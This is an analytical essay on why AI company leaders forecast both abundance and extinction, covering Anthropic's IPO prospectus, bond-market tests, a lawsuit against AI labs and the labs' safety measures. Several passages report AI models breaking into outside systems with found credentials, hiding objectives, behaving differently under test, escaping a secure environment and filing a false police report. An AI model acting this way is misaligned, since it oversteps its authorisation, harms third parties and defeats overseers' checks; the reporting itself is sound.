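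Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. These claims deserve more weight than the sentence about humanity because they are about past events, so buyers could sue if they turned out to be false.

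Anthropic gave several reasons why it might fail to notice a dangerous model:

- AI could speed up its research until new models arrive faster than it can evaluate and safeguard them.
- Models may recognise a test and behave differently. In the September draft, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic called this "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety.
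- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic thinks its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".
- Claude does a growing share of the company's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it.

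Together, these points weaken the reassurance about the break-ins. If models can hide their objectives, a company may find no evidence of hidden objectives even when they exist.

Anthropic wrote that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. An incident far short of human extinction could be that large. Reinsurers, which insure insurers against very large losses, have only about $700 billion of capital worldwide. Amodei had warned in September that a botnet run by AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would strain that capital even if nobody died. Anthropic's statement also weakens Huang's argument that existing liability law is enough.

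### The benefits, and the pressure to keep going

Anthropic's founders wrote in a letter to investors that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself" and that anything so powerful could be used for ill as well as good. The company expected leaps in curing disease and higher productivity in every sector. In the September draft it argued that AI could reshape the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet had. It also expected economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than that of earlier technologies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that the company had committed $200 million to studying the changes with governments.

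US law does little to restrain this kind of optimism. Courts treat vague enthusiasm as "puffery", which they assume no sensible investor relies on, and rarely allow lawsuits over it. If Anthropic had promised a drug approval by a certain date, it could have been sued, but it is unlikely to be sued if AI turns out to matter only as much as electricity.

Mills reported that Anthropic told investors its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, and that the models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, and as saying that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic told investors in October that it had to achieve something close to what Amodei asked lawmakers to limit five weeks later. The two positions are compatible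 if the limits bind every company. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic would adopt embedded evaluators alone but would do the rest of its pacing only with the whole industry.

Anthropic's contracts to buy computing power add to the pressure. The Korea Times put these commitments at nearly $900 billion by the time of the listing. Spread evenly over ten years, that is nearly $90 billion a year, about twice Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Many of the contracts require payment whether or not the company uses the computers, so a long slowdown could leave it with bills it could cover only by growing faster.

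Anthropic's founders together hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors can't outvote them. Investors could still make it expensive for the company to raise more money.

### How SpaceX's filing compares

SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok models, sold shares in June 2026. Risk factors took up 38 of the 277 pages in its filing, or 14 per cent, compared with 28 per cent of Anthropic's.

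The length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger, however. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. According to Axios, Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for that of Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012. But Quantinuum's had 50,400, though the company makes quantum computers, which hardly anyone expects to end humanity.

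Mills wrote that Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in its warnings. If so, SpaceX gave no comparable warning four months earlier, and the two companies' risk factors differ far more than their chief executives' stated odds. Musk had put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 per cent, which is within Amodei's range for a broader set of disasters.

SpaceX had some innocent reasons for saying less. It also earns money from rockets and satellites, and it went public before the July break-ins made loss of control a practical concern for investors. Anthropic had built its reputation on taking AI risk seriously, so customers would have found it strange to leave the subject out, and its lawyers would have thought it dangerous.

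### The sale of 19 November

Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, but strong demand let it charge $83. According to the journalist Andrew Moran, it raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had initially raised in June, and the banks had an option to sell another $12.2 billion of shares. Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, 34 per cent above the offer price. The shares later slipped to around $99, still 19 per cent above the offer price.

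Investors worried mostly about the cost of computing, the industry's debt and whether profits would ever justify either. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow.

The share price is not evidence that investors disbelieved the warning about humanity, because no investment pays out after human extinction. Mowshowitz made this point when he compared Anthropic's shares with its bonds, writing that the two "perform identically" if AI kills everyone.

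Suppose that, if people survive the year, $100 invested in Anthropic becomes $120 and $100 in government bonds becomes $105. A 10 per cent chance of extinction lowers the expected values to $108 and $94.50, but the ratio between them is still 8 to 7. An investor who believes in the danger therefore has no reason to sell the shares and put the money in bonds or a bank.

Someone who expects AI to bring either abundance or extinction has a reason to buy the shares, because the leading AI companies will probably have done well in any future where money is still useful. Refusing to buy them also does almost nothing to reduce the danger, since a person who spends $8,300 provides about a ten-millionth of what Anthropic raised.

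Share prices do respond to dangers that markets and investors would survive. On 14 and 15 September, after Amodei called for a slowdown to reduce the risk of extinction, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in value because traders feared lower spending on chips. The shares recovered after he and Altman stressed that pacing didn't mean investing less.

### A better test: interest rates

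People who expect extinction have a reason to spend now instead of saving, so economists can look for signs of that expectation in interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this test in a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, and a later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. The test uses long-term real rates, meaning what lenders earn after inflation.

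Their argument covers both of the forecasts that AI leaders make. If people expect to be much richer in 2040, an extra dollar then will be worth little to them, so they save less and borrow more today. If they expect to be dead by 2040, the dollar will be worth nothing. Either way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. In a standard simple model,

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's ordinary impatience, *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption, *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1 per cent and *θ* at 1, the model gives:

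| What everyone expects for the next ten years | Real interest rate on a ten-year loan |
|---|---|
| 2% growth, no risk of extinction | 3% |
| 2% growth, extinction risk of 5% per century | 3.05% |
| 2% growth, 10% risk of extinction within the decade | 4% |
| 20% growth, no risk of extinction | 21% |

The second row uses the median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and its effect is far too small to detect. The third uses a figure close to Evan Hubinger's estimate, and its effect would be visible. The fourth uses the growth rate in Amodei's dream scenario for poor countries, and no developed economy has sustained real rates near that level.

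When the essay appeared in January 2023, the US government was paying around 1.5 per cent above inflation on 30-year bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets didn't expect either kind of transformative AI within 30 years. In the later paper they tested the underlying theory using inflation-linked bonds and surveys from many countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

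*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines short-term movements in US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had persuaded investors that abundance or extinction was nearer. In a simple model like the one above, the fall means investors came to expect less growth or to think both abundance and extinction less likely. One possible reason is that traders had feared or hoped for a more powerful model. But there were few major releases, and other economic news also moves bond yields.

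The test is seriously limited as a way to judge extinction fears, because the prospect of abundance affects rates almost as much. In the model, a one-in-ten chance of 20 per cent growth for a decade raises the ten-year rate by about 0.8 points, while the same chance of extinction raises it by about 1 point. Low rates therefore count against a widespread belief in either outcome, but high rates wouldn't show which one people believed in.

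Markets may also fail to reflect what some investors believe. A trader who expects extinction in 2035 can bet against long-term bonds, but she profits only if other traders adopt her view early enough for her to spend the money. She could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, but banks lend against future income, and she would be ruined if she were wrong.

Interest rates also depend on who people expect to receive the gains. Workers who think AI will make the economy rich but eliminate their jobs have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. Rates could therefore fall even when people expect rapid growth, which might help to explain the falls that Andrews and Farboodi found. The simple model also tends to predict higher rates than have occurred in normal times, so changes in rates are more informative than their level.

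Interest rates had risen sharply by September 2026, but this doesn't prove the AI forecasts right. Inflation, government deficits and companies borrowing to build data centres can all raise rates without anyone expecting abundance or extinction. Even if rates measured investors' beliefs perfectly, those beliefs could be wrong.

### The lawsuit against the developers

On 12 November, a week before the shares began trading, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from building more capable models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They allege that the companies knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

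The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows them to challenge a business practice because it violates some other law or policy. They say the companies are interfering with other people's computers and creating a public nuisance, which means a harm to the community's health or comfort. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence.

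Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with past incidents. OpenAI's agents hacked an outside platform, and the company didn't find out until days later. Other AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026) explains that a California law bars a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

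To show that the companies knew of the danger, the plaintiffs quote their leaders:

- Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world"
- Musk's 2023 comment about "civilization destruction"
- Amodei's 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly"
- Anthropic's statement about insurance, from an updated prospectus of 10 November

Courts normally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, but some of these quotations are stronger evidence than others. Altman made his remark, apparently as a joke, six months before OpenAI existed, and Musk made his three months before he launched xAI. Amodei's figure includes outcomes other than extinction. The plaintiffs nevertheless accuse the companies of accepting "terrifying and intolerably high odds" of outcomes that include everyone's death. The insurance passage is more useful to them, because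 Anthropic's lawyers chose the words and the company published them as a considered statement about its business.

Plaintiffs who want to stop a nuisance must show an actual or threatened harm. Even strong proof of what executives believed wouldn't prove that AI is dangerous, because executives can be wrong. The Australian and Philadelphia incidents are better evidence of such harm than anything Altman said in 2015.

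The nonprofits also have to show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is plausible. Persuading one state judge to halt development of a technology that Congress hasn't banned will probably be much harder. The order would also leave Microsoft and every Chinese lab free to continue, and the court would have to decide when a new model counts as "more capable" than an old one.

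An earlier group of plaintiffs tried something similar in June 2023, when internet users sued OpenAI over its use of their data and asked for a temporary freeze on its products. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, they also quoted Altman's joke, including the part about "great companies", and used the comparison between AI and an aeroplane likely to crash. OpenAI has since released far more powerful models.

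State governments have since gone to court too. Florida asked a judge in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states sued the company in October, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports. By 13 November no court had ruled on the nonprofits' case and none of the companies had filed a response.

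The case makes it legally riskier to warn people about AI. Describing a danger in a prospectus helps protect a company from lawsuits by its shareholders, but it also gives members of the public evidence that the company knew. Matthew Platkin, the plaintiffs' lawyer, said the companies "must match their rhetoric with action", according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. Executives could also make the two match by saying less about the dangers. That would offer only limited protection, since the nonprofits also sued Meta, whose chief executive thinks his rivals talk too much about doom.

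## Why the same people forecast both, and what their statements show

The nonprofits' lawyers quote Altman, Musk and Amodei side by side, but the three men spoke to different audiences about different outcomes, and they had different amounts to lose. The table compares these three cases with the other main ones.

| Speaker | Main audience | Best outcome named | Worst outcome named | Number given | Remedy | Cost of speaking |
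|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2023 extinction statement | Press, governments | None | Extinction | None | A "global priority" | Very low |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Survey team | "Extremely good" long-run effect | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | More safety research | Almost none |
| Company chiefs, Yale poll of 2023 | Closed summit, then CNN | Transformed healthcare | Destruction of humanity | 42% said AI could do it within ten years | None reported | Almost none |
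| Altman | Public, senators, partners | Abundant intelligence and energy | "Lights-out for all of us" | None of his own | International body, limits on superintelligence | Low, though plaintiffs quote him |
| Musk | Podcast listeners, investors | Universal high income | Annihilation | 20% | AI that seeks to understand the universe | Low, though plaintiffs quote him |
| Amodei | Essay readers, officials | A century of medical progress in a decade | Collapse of civilisation | 10–25% | Evaluators, speed limits, a federal law | Moderate: conflict with Washington |
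| Hassabis | Interviewers | Radical abundance | Unspecified catastrophe | "Non-zero" | Supports pacing in general | Low |
| Hubinger | Public | None | All humans dead | Over 10% within the decade | None yet for superintelligence | Could have angered his employer |
| Coxon | Public | None | All humans dead by 2030 | None of his own | Stop racing | His job and, reportedly, shares |
| Huang | Television viewers, investors | New industrial revolution | Accidents that existing law covers | 0% by 2030 | Existing law | None |
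| Zuckerberg | Public | Superintelligence for everyone | One party controls the only superintelligence | None | Spread AI widely | None |
| LeCun | Press, researchers | Capable AI that people can control | Large companies shape the rules | "Zero concerns" | A different kind of AI | Low |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Investors | Leaps in curing disease | "Existential risks to humanity" | None | Safeguards and testing | High if false or incomplete |

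Nearly all of these speakers expect AI to transform the world, including Huang and Zuckerberg, who reject the extinction warning. The speakers disagree mainly about whether people can control very capable AI and who should own it.

Musk gave his number on a podcast and Amodei gave his on a conference stage, both at little risk to themselves. The prospectus, where a false statement could cost billions of dollars, doesn't contain such a number. Every executive's remedy also leaves his own company in business. Amodei's would slow Anthropic down and Altman's might limit what OpenAI can sell, but neither man asks the government to close his lab. Coxon, who apparently gave up the most to speak, wasn't an executive.

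### One premise, two forecasts

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". In November he compared AI to the human mind, which can also do great good or great harm.

Forecasts of abundance and of extinction both depend on the premise that machines will outdo people at most intellectual work. Abundance also requires people to keep control of the machines and use them to make cures and cheap goods, while extinction requires that people lose control or that somebody uses the machines to kill. The same abilities could lead to either outcome. Knowledge that helps a scientist design a vaccine can help an attacker design a virus, and an AI agent that can run a laboratory for weeks without supervision can also spend weeks doing something nobody wants.

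Suppose an executive thinks such machines have a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. If they arrive, she sees a 60 per cent chance of abundance and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. Her overall forecasts are then 30 per cent for abundance and 10 per cent for extinction. If new results persuade her that the machines are 90 per cent likely to arrive by 2040, those forecasts rise to 54 and 18 per cent. She can therefore become both more hopeful and more frightened without changing her mind about how dangerous the machines would be.

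Critics can reject the premise, as LeCun does for language models, or accept it but deny that people will lose control, as Huang and Andreessen do. The premise also allows futures that are neither wonderful nor fatal, such as one in which everybody survives but a few people own nearly everything.

The forecasts of abundance and extinction share a premise, so neither supports the other. If AI progress stalls well below human ability, both will be wrong.

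### The argument for building anyway

Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has an obvious reason not to build it. Leaders who build it anyway usually argue as follows:

1. Other people will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. The danger depends on how carefully its builders work.
3. A careful company at the frontier therefore lowers the total risk, both by building safer systems and by getting its rivals to copy its methods.

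Altman relied on the first step in 2015, when he proposed a rival to Google. Amodei concentrates on the other two. In the second part of his pacing essay, he objects to picturing AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks builders can change the odds. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top." For example, when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

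He also admits that although a company can do more to pull its rivals towards safer practices if it leads them, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safer practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the faster race.

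### How much extra racing would cancel the benefit?

Some invented numbers can show what the argument requires. Suppose that the first lab to build superintelligence determines what happens to everyone, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if that lab is careless and 10 per cent if it is careful. If a careful lab joins a race among careless ones and has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first, the risk falls from 20 per cent to 17 per cent (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20).

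But another competitor also leaves every lab less time for safety work. If the extra racing raises every lab's risk by a fraction *x*, the total risk becomes 17 × (1 + *x*) per cent, which returns to 20 per cent when *x* is about 0.18. The careful lab therefore makes the world more dangerous if its entry pushes the careless labs' risk above about 23.5 per cent and its own above about 11.8 per cent.

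| Assumptions about the careful lab | Rise in every lab's risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 30% chance of finishing first, half as dangerous as its rivals | 18% |
| 10% chance of finishing first, half as dangerous | 5% |
| 60% chance of finishing first, half as dangerous | 43% |
| 30% chance of finishing first, only a tenth less dangerous | 3% |
| As in the first row, and its rivals copy enough to cut their own risk by a tenth | 28% |

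The argument is therefore strong for a company that leads the field, is much safer than the others and has imitators, but very weak for one that is only slightly safer.

An 18 per cent rise in risk can also be expressed as lost time for safety work. If each extra year of that work cuts the risk by a tenth, the careful lab cancels its benefit by bringing superintelligence forward by about a year and a half. If each year cuts the risk by a quarter, seven months is enough. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The greater he thinks that reduction is, the less Anthropic can have sped up the field before doing more harm than good, and nobody has measured how much it has sped up the field.

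The result also changes if any lab, not just the winner, can cause a catastrophe. Four labs that each carry an independent 5 per cent risk produce a total risk of 18.5 per cent. Adding a fifth, more careful lab with a risk of 2.5 per cent still raises the total to 20.6 per cent. To offset that increase, the fifth lab's example would have to lead the others to cut their risk from 5 to about 4.4 per cent each. The break-ins of July 2026 resemble this case more than a race with one winner, since OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face no matter how carefully anyone else worked. Anthropic acknowledges part of the difficulty in its prospectus, warning that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

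The claim that others will build AI has become truer partly because people acted on it by starting companies, each of which gave the next founder another rival to cite. OpenAI's founders made this argument about Google. Several OpenAI employees then left to build AI more carefully at Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after concluding that he couldn't stop the race.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, a question from the blogger Scott Alexander. Someone who builds AI only because others will should say yes. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He cites the danger that authoritarian states will get there first, but also AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. His case for building therefore doesn't rest only on what his rivals would do. It also depends on the large medical forecasts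 being roughly right.

### The public has not consented

Even if a careful lab lowers the total risk, the people it exposes to the remaining risk never agreed to it. Coxon accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". The calculations above don't settle his objection, which is to who is making the bet as well as to the odds. A surgeon who operates without a patient's permission wrongs the patient even if the operation improves the patient's chances.

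The gains and dangers also fall on different people. Shareholders and employees would receive much of the money if Anthropic succeeds, while everyone would die in an extinction. Amodei wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slowing down would allow more time for public debate. It is unclear whether this would also give people a say in whether companies build AI.

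Defenders of the labs can reply that nobody voted on electricity or the internet either, and that elected governments could ban frontier training but haven't. This is a reasonable answer to Americans, whose president has rejected new limits, but a poor one to people elsewhere, who bear the same risk and can't vote for him. Some people with incurable diseases would accept the risk, and a ban would override their wishes. Since unanimous consent is impossible, the objection is best understood as a demand that governments, rather than companies, decide how much risk is acceptable.

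### Sincere belief

If leaders believe their warnings, we would expect them to have given those warnings before they could make money from them, to say the same in private, and in some cases to persist when it hurts them. The record fits these predictions fairly well. Legg and Altman wrote about extinction before they had products to sell, and Amodei co-wrote research on preventing AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. When the journalist Garrison Lovely asked an employee of a leading lab whether its founders took the danger seriously, the employee, who had discussed it with them privately, answered, "Usually it's quite a genuine concern."

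More recent evidence comes from Hubinger's reply to Coxon, quoted in The State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic, his employer, had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he said the risk from current models was low. He wrote this under his own name, weeks before the company expected to publish its prospectus.

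Some evidence suggests the opposite. Lovely noticed that Altman had become more reassuring as OpenAI grew. In November 2023, Altman said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct".

Anyone who has devoted a career to building AI carefully has a motive to settle on a risk estimate that is high enough to make careful builders necessary but low enough to make building AI defensible. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent meets both conditions, though he may sincerely believe it.

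### Marketing and "criti-hype"

According to this explanation, warning that AI could destroy the world advertises how powerful it is. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* credits the word "criti-hype" to Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vinsel used it in a 2021 essay for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology but changes the promised benefits into dangers. He was mostly complaining about academics and journalists. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI companies and said of such fears, "that's what people tell you when they're selling something".

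In late 2024, Lovely compared the specialised labs with the large technology companies to test whether fear sells AI. If it does, the companies with the most AI to sell should spread it, but most of their leaders had not. The chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could cause extinction. Among the current leaders of the technology giants, only Musk had said so explicitly. The heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia dismissed the danger or stressed the benefits, and Apple's Tim Cook avoided the question. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven during a two-year period in which the company's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion.

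The comparison shows that a company can make large profits from AI without frightening anyone. It doesn't rule out marketing as a motive for the warnings, because a small lab with one product needs attention more than Microsoft does. Comparing labs that sell similar products is more revealing. A *Financial Times* analysis found that in 2026 about five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. If warnings were simply good advertising, OpenAI would presumably use more of them.

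Anthropic's warnings distinguish it from competitors, as The State of AI pointed out, but they also have drawbacks. When Washington barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models in 2026, some technologists blamed the company's own warnings. The State of AI also doubted the theory that Coxon's resignation was a stunt to promote the share sale, since no bank wants investors to read before the sale that the company has no plan for its most serious danger.

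Marketing explains the forecasts of abundance much better than it explains the warnings of extinction. Musk told Tesla's shareholders that the company's robot would end poverty, and Altman predicted a renaissance while appearing beside a business partner. Marketing may also explain why leaders mention extinction and abundance together, since both make AI sound important.

### Shaping regulation

Critics also suspect leaders of frightening governments into passing rules that favor their companies. *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings to restrict smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the largest labs were creating "a wall or a moat", Hindustan Times reported.

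California's Senate Bill 1047 was a good test of whether AI companies wanted rules against catastrophe. The 2024 bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits if they failed to prevent certain disasters.

| Company or person | Position on extinction risk | Position on SB 1047 |
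|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement | Opposed it, preferring federal rules |
| Google | Hassabis signed the 2023 statement | Opposed it |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the 2023 statement | Sought changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| Musk | Warned repeatedly | Supported it |
| Meta | Zuckerberg and LeCun dismissed the danger | Opposed it |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The simple version of the theory doesn't fit OpenAI and Google, which lobbied against binding rules on the danger their leaders had described. Another version, in which a company calls for ambitious regulation in general but opposes a particular bill, fits OpenAI better. Altman had asked the Senate to require licences fifteen months before OpenAI publicly opposed the California bill.

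Amodei's proposals of November 2026 contain evidence for both sides. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law he wants would apply only to frontier companies and leave states free to pass stricter rules. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to write lenient rules for itself would normally want a single federal law that overrides state laws and limits its liability.

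Exempting small companies doesn't satisfy everyone, because a successful start-up would lose the exemption just as it began to threaten the leaders. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrased Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, as arguing that when regulation applies to labs with large legal teams, the established companies end up drafting it and "close the club behind them". Le Pogam also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and none about aligning the officials who would control it.

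The choice of inspectors is a better target for criticism. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that many of the likely inspectors have financial or personal ties to Anthropic's circle. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press that the companies were drawing up their own auditing standards rather than asking for more oversight from that centre. Such ties don't prove a bad motive, and Congress could deal with them by having a public agency choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the labs.

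### Recruitment and rivalry

Few people can train frontier models, and many of them worry about what they are building. If warnings help recruit these people, we would expect leaders to aim them at researchers and labs to compete over which is the most responsible. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits came because of its responsible practices, and Coxon joined the company for its reputation on safety.

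Mowshowitz suspects that candidates sometimes praise a practice because they want the job, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. Even so, a company that hires people by promising caution has made that promise harder to break, because those employees can resign in public, as Coxon did, or sign letters, as more than a thousand lab employees did in July. The State of AI thought the simplest explanation of Coxon's departure was that a lab that seeks out people who fear extinction will occasionally hire someone who acts on that fear.

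Rivalry explains who warns about whom. Altman feared Google early on, and Musk later feared OpenAI. Rivals can still be sincere, because people who distrust a competitor's values may believe that the competitor will cause a disaster. But rivalry makes them poor judges of whether their own company is any safer.

### Legal caution

Legal caution explains the conditional sentence about humanity in Anthropic's prospectus, because lawyers want warnings in documents that investors can sue over. Nolan reports that the prospectus also lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. Legal caution can't explain warnings in essays, posts on X or interviews, where lawyers usually want silence because a warning gives plaintiffs evidence and does little to protect the company.

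None of the five explanations covers every statement. Sincere belief best fits the early warnings and the employees' statements, marketing fits the promises of abundance, and legal caution fits the prospectus. Recruitment helps explain why Anthropic warns more than OpenAI does. It is reasonable to suspect that companies seek a regulatory advantage in the details of particular proposals, but this does little to explain why leaders began to talk about extinction.

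### What the companies did

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change follows from the argument for building anyway, since pausing could raise the total risk if it let a careless rival take the lead. But a company in a close race can nearly always say that its lead is too small to pause.

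The labs devote a small share of their research computing to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gave the safety share as 6 to 12 per cent, but EconoTimes explains that the 12 per cent was for research driven by AI.

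The figure comes from a single week just before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, so it doesn't reflect any later change in Anthropic's priorities. It may also understate Anthropic's safety effort, because some safety research needs skilled people more than chips. OpenAI's record is no better. In 2023 it promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on superintelligence, but *Fortune* reported a year later that the team had never received it.

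The labs kept releasing models while their leaders called for a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier.

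OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. In September it stopped training its most capable models after another agent escaped a secure environment, and decided not to resume training the model responsible. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation", Hindustan Times reported. Customers would object to that fault too, so the decision doesn't prove OpenAI feared a catastrophe. Citing safety, Altman also said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, and he called even a 10 per cent risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable".

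Anthropic took its most costly step after its share sale. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November until at least January. He said that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

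Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Other comparisons make it look smaller:

- METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, even a year with six completely idle weeks would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.
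- The weeks were not idle. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the delay.
- Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate it grows by about 17 per cent in six weeks, so the delayed model could get more computing power than it would have had in November.

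Investors didn't punish the company. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors, while Anthropic imposes only 14 days on itself. The difference could reflect a fear of falling behind rivals or a preference for promises that are easy to keep. He has promised to extend the training delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. Whether he keeps that promise will help show which explanation is right, particularly if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime.

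Another of his promises has so far been only partly kept. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access, but not the full employee-like access they had announced, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

### Forecasts that attract money and staff

Whatever leaders believe, their forecasts have effects. Scholars in the sociology of expectations study how ideas about a technology's future influence what people do now. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, treat an expectation as a current picture of what a technology will be able to do. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that these pictures provide much of the momentum behind new technologies, especially before anyone has shown that a product is useful, when investors have little else to base their decisions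 on.

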